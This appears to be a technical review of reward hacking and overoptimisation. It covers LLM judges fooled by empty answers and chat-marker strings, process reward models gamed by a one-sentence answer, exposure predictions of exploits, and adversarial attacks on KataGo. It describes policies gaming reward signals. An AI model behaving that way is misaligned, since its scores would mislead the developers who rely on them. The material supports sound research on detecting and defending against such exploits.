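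The policies mostly used a different exploit from the ones the search had found. With the original judge, 88% of the false rewards went to empty responses. Many of the search's strings imitated chat markers, but only a few hundred of the roughly 13,000 wrongly rewarded outputs did. The fine-tuned judge rejected nearly all the empty responses, so training on the search's results also protected it against an exploit the search had missed.

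Of two other judges, the one that did better in the search did worse in training. Strings found by the search fooled Omni-Judge on at least 96% of questions in the three mathematics sets, but training the small policy never exposed this weakness and did not collapse. The same strings almost never fooled General-verifier in mathematics, yet all five runs that used it as the reward collapsed. When a solution stopped before reaching an answer, General-verifier generated one itself and marked the solution correct.

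## Testing by optimising a policy against the score

A judge can resist adversarial strings found by search and still fail when a policy is trained against it, as General-verifier did. A developer who plans to optimise against a value function therefore needs a test that includes an optimiser. In a *closed-loop test*, the developer uses training or selection to raise the learned score and tracks quality with a gold score that the optimiser never receives.

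### Running the test

Best-of-$n$ is the cheapest version. The starting policy writes $N$ responses to each prompt, and the developer scores all of them with both the learned function and the gold measure. This single batch gives a result for every $n$ up to $N$. With the responses in order of learned score, lowest first, the response in position $i$ wins a random group of $n$ with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

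because the other members of the group must all come from the $i-1$ responses below it. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold score of best-of-$n$. Suppose $N=4$ and the gold scores, in that order, are 1, 3, 4 and 2. The expected gold score is 2.5 for one sample, 2.83 for best-of-2, 2.5 for best-of-3 and 2 for best-of-4, so a little selection helps and more does harm.

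The reinforcement-learning version trains a policy on the learned score and, at regular intervals, grades its answers to held-out prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using judges that mark each response against a list of criteria. It tracks the gold score, the gap between the gold and learned scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the gold judge rejects. It also tracks the reward on the training task, because a repair can appear to protect the gold score when it has only slowed training.

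Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approximate an optimised policy without training one. They draw 8,192 responses per prompt and weight each in proportion to $e^{b\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is its learned score. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight $1/b$ has this form. The check takes little compute, but it can't detect an exploit that is missing from the sample.

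The developer standardises both scores using their means and standard deviations over the starting policy's responses, then plots them against the amount of optimisation, measured by $n$, training steps or KL divergence. The curves usually diverge before the gold score peaks. A widening gap means the learned score overstates the improvement, though quality may still be rising. The gold score may rise to a peak and then fall, but Wahi notes that true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

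### Choosing the gold measure

For tasks with checkable answers, a program is usually the best gold measure. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used one that checks whether the policy's final answer to a maths problem matches the reference answer. The program agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 responses, and in the other five it rejected correct answers because they were not in the required box.

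Open-ended tasks need people or stronger judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading models from different companies and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. If each judge errs 10% of the time, independently of the others, the panel wrongly accepts only 0.1% of unmet criteria but recognises only 73% of met ones. This strictness suits a search for exploits, but it doesn't remove errors that all three judges share. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth.

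The effect of errors in the gold measure depends on the kind of error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training. The gold score can be broken down the same way. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a fixed bias shifts the whole gold curve up or down, so it cannot make the gold score fall while the learned score rises.

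A bias that varies with the response is more dangerous, especially if the learned score shares it. Suppose the learned score is quality plus twice the length, and the gold score is quality plus length, with quality and length in standard units. If training raises length by 1 and lowers quality by 0.5, the learned score rises by 1.5 and the gold score by 0.5, even though quality has fallen. Conversely, a gold judge that marks down long answers could make the gold score fall when quality hasn't.

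Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran into this problem with creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold measure was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes for stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people had written all of those stories, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it judges stories from an optimised policy. The gold judge clearly favoured policies trained with one type of reward judge over those trained with another. A different judge compared 80 pairs of their stories and chose the favoured type 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories at the gold score's peak began with the same line.

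The gold measure should therefore come from different data and a different model family than the learned score, and people should check it on responses from late in training. If quality peaks at different points under two plausible gold measures, the developer doesn't know where the true peak is.

### The first overoptimisation curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured these curves systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Fitting a curve takes many gold scores, and human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model in place of a human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response it scored higher in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy,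 by best-of-$n$ or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are also more complex than a reward model can capture.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed a different formula for each method:

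$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Each method has its own constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. The numbers below use invented constants.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Peak position, $d^*$ | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
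| Constants in the example | $\alpha=1,\ \beta=0.25$ | $\alpha=1,\ \beta=0.5$ |
| $d^*$ | 2 | 2.72 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 nats | 7.4 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| KL divergence where the gain is back to zero | 16 nats | 55 nats |

One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but that is its position.

The paper converts the best-of-$n$ peak into a number of samples using $\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - (n-1)/n$, which reaches 4 nats at about $n = 147$. The gain in the example is 0.83 at best-of-10, 1.00 at best-of-100, 0.95 at best-of-1,000 and 0.81 at best-of-10,000. The peak is so flat that a small test could miss it. With 400 prompts and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of an average score is 0.05, about as large as the drop from the peak to best-of-1,000. Wahi points out that the KL formula is an upper bound. For the language model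 with one overrated output, it gives 3.6 nats for best-of-100, but the true figure was 0.34.

The best-of-$n$ formula still fit the data up to $n = 60{,}000$, although the researchers chose it using only data up to $n = 1{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a KL limit found with one method doesn't carry over to the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

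The curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 returned one about potholes, which scored 0.55, so the gold model gave a wrong answer a higher score than the right one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the difference between the gold labels and what people want. They also warn that errors may be correlated across reward models, which would make a synthetic test look better than a real one.

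### How model size and data move the peak

Larger proxy reward models withstood more optimisation. Gao and colleagues held the policy and the amount of data fixed and found that $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on size, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by lowering $\beta$. If $\beta$ in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak gain rises from 1.36 to 1.79, and the peak moves from 7.4 to 20 nats.

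More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons was no better than training for one, while training on 8,000 different comparisons was much better. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

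Aouad and colleagues looked for a law that covers data and optimisation together. In their theoretical model, gold scores are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, the data contain $M$ comparisons, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. A policy that moves $K$ nats from its starting point can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

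The second term arises because the $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data give no information about the rest. Even a policy that always picked the best relevant response among those $2M$ would gain only about the difference between the highest of $2pM$ normal draws and their mean. If $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%. Moving the policy further than $\ln(1+2pM)$ nats can't raise the ceiling at all. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the formula describes how a KL budget should grow with the data but not how large it should be.

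Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they barely distinguish the two logarithmic curves. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from the starting policy rather than training a new one.

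Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

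*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policies trained on it. Raychev and colleagues found cases where the more accurate model produced the worse policy. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate their gold judge. "Thinking" judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and "answer-only" judges gave the verdict directly. To train a policy, they repeatedly had it write two stories for a prompt, had the judge choose one, and used a DPO update to make the chosen story more likely.

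At every size, the thinking judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the answer-only judge reached the higher peak gold rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%. The two types of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause, and the lead depends on a gold judge whose preferences a second judge did not clearly confirm. Comparing checkpoints from one training run avoids the difference in method. One thinking judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

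Larger judges helped here as well. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the average of the five best gold ratings rose from 1,467 with an answer-only judge of the same size to 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter one and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a judge as large as the policy is large enough.

The length of the test can change its result. In one experiment, a policy trained by a thinking judge peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained by an off-the-shelf judge scored 542. The off-the-shelf judge therefore looks better if final scores are compared, but worse if peaks are. With thinking judges, larger policies also peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and smaller ones near the end. This needn't contradict the earlier finding that policy size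 hardly affects when the peak occurs, because Gao and colleagues measured the peak's position in KL divergence, not training steps.

### Process reward models under increasing pressure

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested process reward models for mathematics under three levels of pressure: fixed edits, optimised tokens and policy training. They used two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The Skywork models estimate the chance of success after each step, so the last step's score is used to rate the whole solution. The Qwen model is designed to find the first error, so its rating for the whole solution is the lowest step score.

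The fixed edits make up PRM-BiasBench, which is built from ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error. GPT-4o edited the solutions or their questions in eight ways. Four of the edits preserve the reasoning, and the other four damage it or separate it from its question. The table gives the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter models.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
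|---|---:|---:|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| A different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| A false assumption in the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording hardly changed either model's scores, so both passed the style tests. They responded much less consistently to damaged reasoning. Skywork lowered its score by only 0.15 on average when a solution contained a made-up assumption. For solutions paired with a different question, the paper's text conflicts with its averages. According to the text, Skywork penalised most of them heavily and Qwen's scores hardly changed, but the average fall is larger for Qwen.

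The next level used gradients to find tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The optimiser started with a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position and gradually pushed each one towards a single token. It trained on eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. Tiwari and colleagues then added the same tokens to eight AIME 2025 solutions.

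| Model | AIME 2024: no tokens → 100 tokens | AIME 2025: no tokens → same 100 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The small Skywork model gave near-perfect scores to flawed solutions, including new ones. The tokens that produced these scores were mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks. Scores stayed high after slight changes to the tokens, so an optimiser wouldn't have to find one exact string.

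The attack failed on Qwen. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's use of the lowest step score, since improving one step doesn't help if another still scores badly. But they inserted the tokens before the solution for Qwen and after it for Skywork, which could explain part of the difference. The search on Qwen also ended below its starting score, so its failure is weak evidence that no successful attack exists.

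Both process reward models tested at the last level, policy training, failed. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, using the process reward model as the only source of reward. They used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several responses per prompt and reinforces those that score above their group's average. With the small Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so a reward model that only detects errors gives it the maximum score.

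The researchers rephrased the Skywork policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, to see what the policy had learned. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so style accounted for $(0.641-0.472)/(0.641-0.246) = 43\%$ of the gain from training. The same kind of edit had barely changed scores in the fixed test, which used a larger Skywork model and ordinary solutions. The remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning either, because accuracy stayed near zero.

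These problems were probably too hard for such a small policy, and the study did not include a run with a correct reward for comparison. It shows that the reward can rise without any gain in accuracy, but not how much these models would harm a policy that could solve the problems.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A training run reveals a flaw only after the policy has started to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict the first exploited flaw from measurements made before training. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they defined a pattern's *exposure* as

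$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and $f$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is the expected number of false rewards per step at the start of training.

One of their runs used 32 prompts per step with eight responses each, so $N = 256$. Of the starting policy's responses, 2.13% claimed that an advanced algorithm had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time, so the exposure is $256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 = 3.3$. Another 0.59% claimed that a proof existed without giving one, and the judge accepted this 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. Based on acceptance rate alone, the policy would be expected to exploit the proof claim first. It exploited the algorithm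 claim first, as exposure predicted, at step 60, which is within the predicted range of steps 44 to 153.

The policy in these experiments was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained by GRPO for 300 steps on maths problems with the judge as its only reward. It rarely produced such patterns by itself, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with examples of 14 known patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that how often the policy produced a pattern did not depend on how easily the pattern fooled the judge. They counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

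The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. Six other runs seeded only two patterns together, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and the pattern exploited first again had the higher exposure every time.

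Acceptance rate alone still helps identify which patterns are at risk. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher acceptance rate 93.7% of the time. Overall accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. One judge with 97.9% accuracy on the policy's own answers was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one of three.

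Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. GRPO explains why. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses, an accepted response gets an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On hard prompts, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses early in training, which gives $A = 1.87$. On easy prompts they accepted about 64%, which gives $A = 0.70$. An accepted exploit therefore has about 2.7 times as much weight in the policy update on a hard prompt as on an easy one. On an easy prompt, a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time scores lower on average than an ordinary answer, so training tends to suppress it. The hard and easy prompts came partly from different sources, which may have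 contributed to the difference.

Exposure predicts which exploit appears first, but that exploit may not persist. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the other pattern had replaced the first by step 300. Once the first exploit makes up most of a group, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain an advantage.

The main limitation is the seeding, which replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs with planted patterns. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses showed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the total exposure would be below 0.03, whereas no pattern in the main runs was exploited with an exposure below 1.92. Three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation. The results also come from one small policy and short training runs, and the 12 successes share three starting policies.

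A list of known patterns can also omit the one that matters, such as the empty responses that Li, Wu and Liu's search missed. A developer can reduce this risk by sampling responses from the starting policy, grading them with both the judge and a gold checker, and grouping the wrong answers that the judge accepts. At 256 responses per step, an exposure of 1.92 corresponds to about 30 such answers in a sample of 4,000. A pattern that never appears in the sample could still emerge later in a long run.

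## Testing by training an opponent: the Go experiments

In a two-player game, a developer can test a value function by training an opponent to beat the agent that uses it. The rules determine the winner, so the test needs no separate gold score. If a weak player keeps beating a strong agent, the agent probably misjudges some kind of position that this player can create.

The most thorough tests of this kind used KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

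### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then explores possible continuations. It starts from the current position and repeatedly walks down the tree of explored moves, adding one new position each time. When it is KataGo's turn in position $x$, the search follows the move to the position $c$ with the highest value of

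$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)-1}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over all the positions explored from $c$ onwards, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for the move, and $N$ is the number of explored positions. The second term favours plausible moves that the search has explored little, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. At the opponent's turns, the search favours low values instead. KataGo then usually plays the move it explored most. The number of *visits* is the number of these walks per move.

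Search can correct a wrong value estimate, but only after it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. Suppose the network outputs 0.99 until KataGo loses a large group and 0 afterwards. If 50 of the 1,000 positions explored after a move come after the loss, the average is still 0.94. Once the search has found the opponent's winning replies, searching longer would send more visits to them and lower the average.

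KataGo learns by playing against itself, with its policy output trained to match the results of the search and its value output trained to predict the final results of the games. Both players share one network, so if it wrongly rates a shape as safe, neither player is likely to attack that shape, and the games will rarely contain the positions that would correct the mistake. Self-play can therefore cover very little of how other opponents might play, even though it covers KataGo's own play well.

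### Training against a frozen victim

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an *adversary* to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the *victim*. The adversary could affect the victim's input only by placing stones or passing, like any player, whereas an attack on an agent's sensor readings alters the input directly. During training, the adversary could query the victim's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights or gradients.

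The adversary used its own, much smaller network and a modified tree search. The search worked as usual on the adversary's turns, but on the victim's turns it sampled a move from the victim's policy output. The adversary therefore planned against KataGo's likely replies rather than those its own network would predict. This method inaccurately treats the victim as if it did no search, but simulating the victim's full search at each of those turns would multiply the computation by the victim's search budget.

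The adversary trained only on its own moves, since the aim was to exploit the victim, not imitate it. A randomly initialised network would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, so the adversary first faced early versions of it playing without search. It moved on to later versions, and then to more search visits, whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass in a row. KataGo without search passed in 247 of 250 games and lost all of them, although its value output gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's network, which had trained on such positions, predicted the scores accurately.

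Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule against passing too early. The rule stopped this adversary completely, but when they repeated the training against the protected version, they found a more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

The second adversary starts by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. For most of this time KataGo could save the ring by capturing the weak group inside, which would free some space, but it plays elsewhere. The adversary then captures the whole ring and wins the game.

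In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began the trap at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a person who had played for a few months might find. In games like this, the value estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often one move before the capture. A monitor that raised an alarm when the estimate fell would have been too late.

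The adversary won these shares of games against the strongest KataGo network of the time:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is far stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. With 50 games at each of the two largest budgets, the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be chance.

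The adversary plays Go at a beginner's level, and a novice on the research team beat it. So it wins by exploiting a specific error, not by playing better. More than one sequence of moves can trigger that error. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

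### Defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by adding examples of the attack to the training data. From December 2022, 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-made positions containing rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. But after further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

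In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a more extensively trained version of this defence and two other defences. Their first new adversary used a *gift attack* against the December 2023 network. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to capture one back, but the adversary has arranged the board so that the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves that this rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply when KataGo searched more.

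Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a newer cyclic attack to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack won none of more than 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Then Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary, which formed a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

Their own first defence, *iterated adversarial training*, alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the adversary against the improved victim. At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against. The ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, still won 42% of games against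 the final victim at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also trained another adversary from an early, non-cyclic checkpoint, without access to the intermediate victims. It learned another cyclic attack, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a *vision transformer*. A convolutional layer combines information from nearby points, so it takes many layers to relate opposite sides of the board, although KataGo also has components that pool information from the whole board. A transformer layer can relate distant points directly. The new program reached the level of a top human professional. The original adversary, unmodified, won 2.5% of games against it, and a fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits.

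In the table, the attacker's compute includes any earlier adversary from which it started. The victim's compute includes its ordinary training.

| Victim | Adversary | Attacker's compute as share of victim's | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
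| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

Wang and colleagues had estimated that the original attack used 14% as much compute as training KataGo did. The figure here is 10% because it is based on a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

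These percentages can understate how much compute the attacks took relative to the defence, because the victim's total includes training the original KataGo network. Tseng and colleagues measure compute in GPU-days, each equal to one day's work by a V100 graphics processor. Of the nine-round victim's 28,296 GPU-days, 21,681 went into the original network. The defence added about 6,600, mostly for training the adversaries it needed. The ninth adversary took slightly more, 7,337 in total, but an attacker who already had the eighth would have needed only another 1,005, or 15% of what the defence used.

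### Three definitions of robustness

In image recognition, researchers often call a classifier robust if no small change to the pixels alters its answer. Go has no obvious equivalent of a small change, so Tseng and colleagues propose three other definitions.

A system is *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could not take over and do substantially better. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, but the person gets no hindsight and must improve the result consistently and on purpose. All the defended programs fail this test, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the group inside the ring.

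*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute that an attacker needs to train a successful adversary. For a policy $\pi$ and a level $p$,

$$T_p(\pi) = \min\{\text{training compute of an adversary that beats } \pi \text{ at least } 1-p \text{ of the time}\}$$

where the adversary may use no more compute per move than $\pi$ does. Dividing by the compute used to train $\pi$ gives a relative figure. At $p = 0.5$ this is at most 100%, because repeating the victim's own training would produce an equal opponent that wins half the games.

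Nobody can try every attack, so an experiment can only set an upper limit on relative robustness. The May 2024 network lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits to an adversary with 9% of its compute, so its relative robustness at $p = 0.5$ is at most 9%. At the same number of visits, the ninth adversary won 42% of games against the nine-round victim, which is less than half and so sets no limit. At 4,096 visits, it won 59%, which sets a limit of 26%.

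The attack on the vision transformer used 467% of the victim's training compute, so it shows that the weakness exists but not whether an attack could succeed with little compute. Fine-tuning alone took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the 563 used to train the victim. Both percentages are high partly because training this victim took so little compute.

*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a system overcomes an attack as it gets more compute per move, compared with how quickly extra search helps it beat a copy of itself with a fixed budget. The defended programs did fairly well against the gift attack and the fresh cyclic adversary, whose win rates fell steeply as search increased. They needed more extra search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves. Developers should state the search budget with any claim of robustness, since the nine-round victim looks weak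 against the fresh adversary at 512 visits and strong at 4,096.

### Why the value estimate fails

Missing data is the simplest explanation. Rings are rare in normal play, and Wu's added examples corrected most of the known errors. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a rule of thumb for whether an *eye*, an empty point enclosed by a group, protects the group from capture. The rule depends on who controls the four diagonal corners around the eye. It works for ordinary groups but can fail when a group loops back on itself. A network that has learned something like this rule would misjudge some rings despite being right on almost all of its training data.

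Training on more examples has not produced a general solution. According to Wu, people usually understand the idea after a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of many combinations of ring size, eyes and neighbouring groups. He considers the underlying problem unsolved. The nine rounds of training support this view. The attacks differed in the size and location of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, yet each victim's defence failed against the next variation.

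Wu had also suggested that the architecture could be a cause. As information travels around the ring through the network's layers, the network may not detect that it has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same empty points several times and rate the group as much safer than it is. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a stone or two, enough to break the ring, and found large differences in a few channels of one layer. Training on rings changed the same channels. These results locate part of the error but do not confirm that the network counts points more than once.

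The vision transformer also misjudges cyclic positions, so convolution alone is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues built a ring position on an 11-by-11 board that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. The error occurs even on this small board, so it does not require a ring too large for the network to take in. But the transformer had only 16 layers, and a much deeper one might do better. Tseng and colleagues also mention a hybrid of the two architectures that resisted cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable.

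Too little search may also be a cause. In that small position, raising the search budget to 2,048 visits lowered the estimate for White from 79.9% to 6.5%. Wang and colleagues examined ten lost games at the last point where KataGo could still have won. It had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but preferred a winning move in eight with 500,000.

Deeper search can compensate for an error in the value function when the consequences come soon, but adversaries can learn to delay them. In a sample of games that an adversary won against KataGo at ten million visits, it captured the ring an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it, compared with 6.4 in games against a low-search version. In five positions from games KataGo lost at one million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

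The evidence best fits a combination of these causes, in which self-play rarely produces rings, the network generalises badly from the examples it sees, and search fails to correct the estimate in time. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely common cause because the convolutional and transformer programs share it. They have not tested a strong program trained another way, so the cause could also be a more general weakness of deep learning.

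### Did the defences make attacks harder?

Despite the negative results, the defences seem to have made attacks harder to train. Against the undefended network, an early version of the original adversary reached a 94% win rate at 4,096 visits after 1,206 GPU-days. Against the May 2023 network, 1,155 additional GPU-days raised the same adversary's win rate only to 47%, and Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that reaching 90% would take 10,000. The fresh adversary also stalled against the nine-round victim, winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits after 1,401 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues therefore thought that much more adversarial training might make attacks require an impractical amount of compute.

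Later results weaken that hope. Starting from the 2023 adversary, a new one needed only 293 more GPU-days of training to win 75% of games at 4,096 visits against the May 2024 network, which had received far more training on rings. Attackers, like defenders, can reuse earlier work. The compute an attack needs is also hard to predict from a training curve, because the original adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before its win rate against high-search victims suddenly rose.

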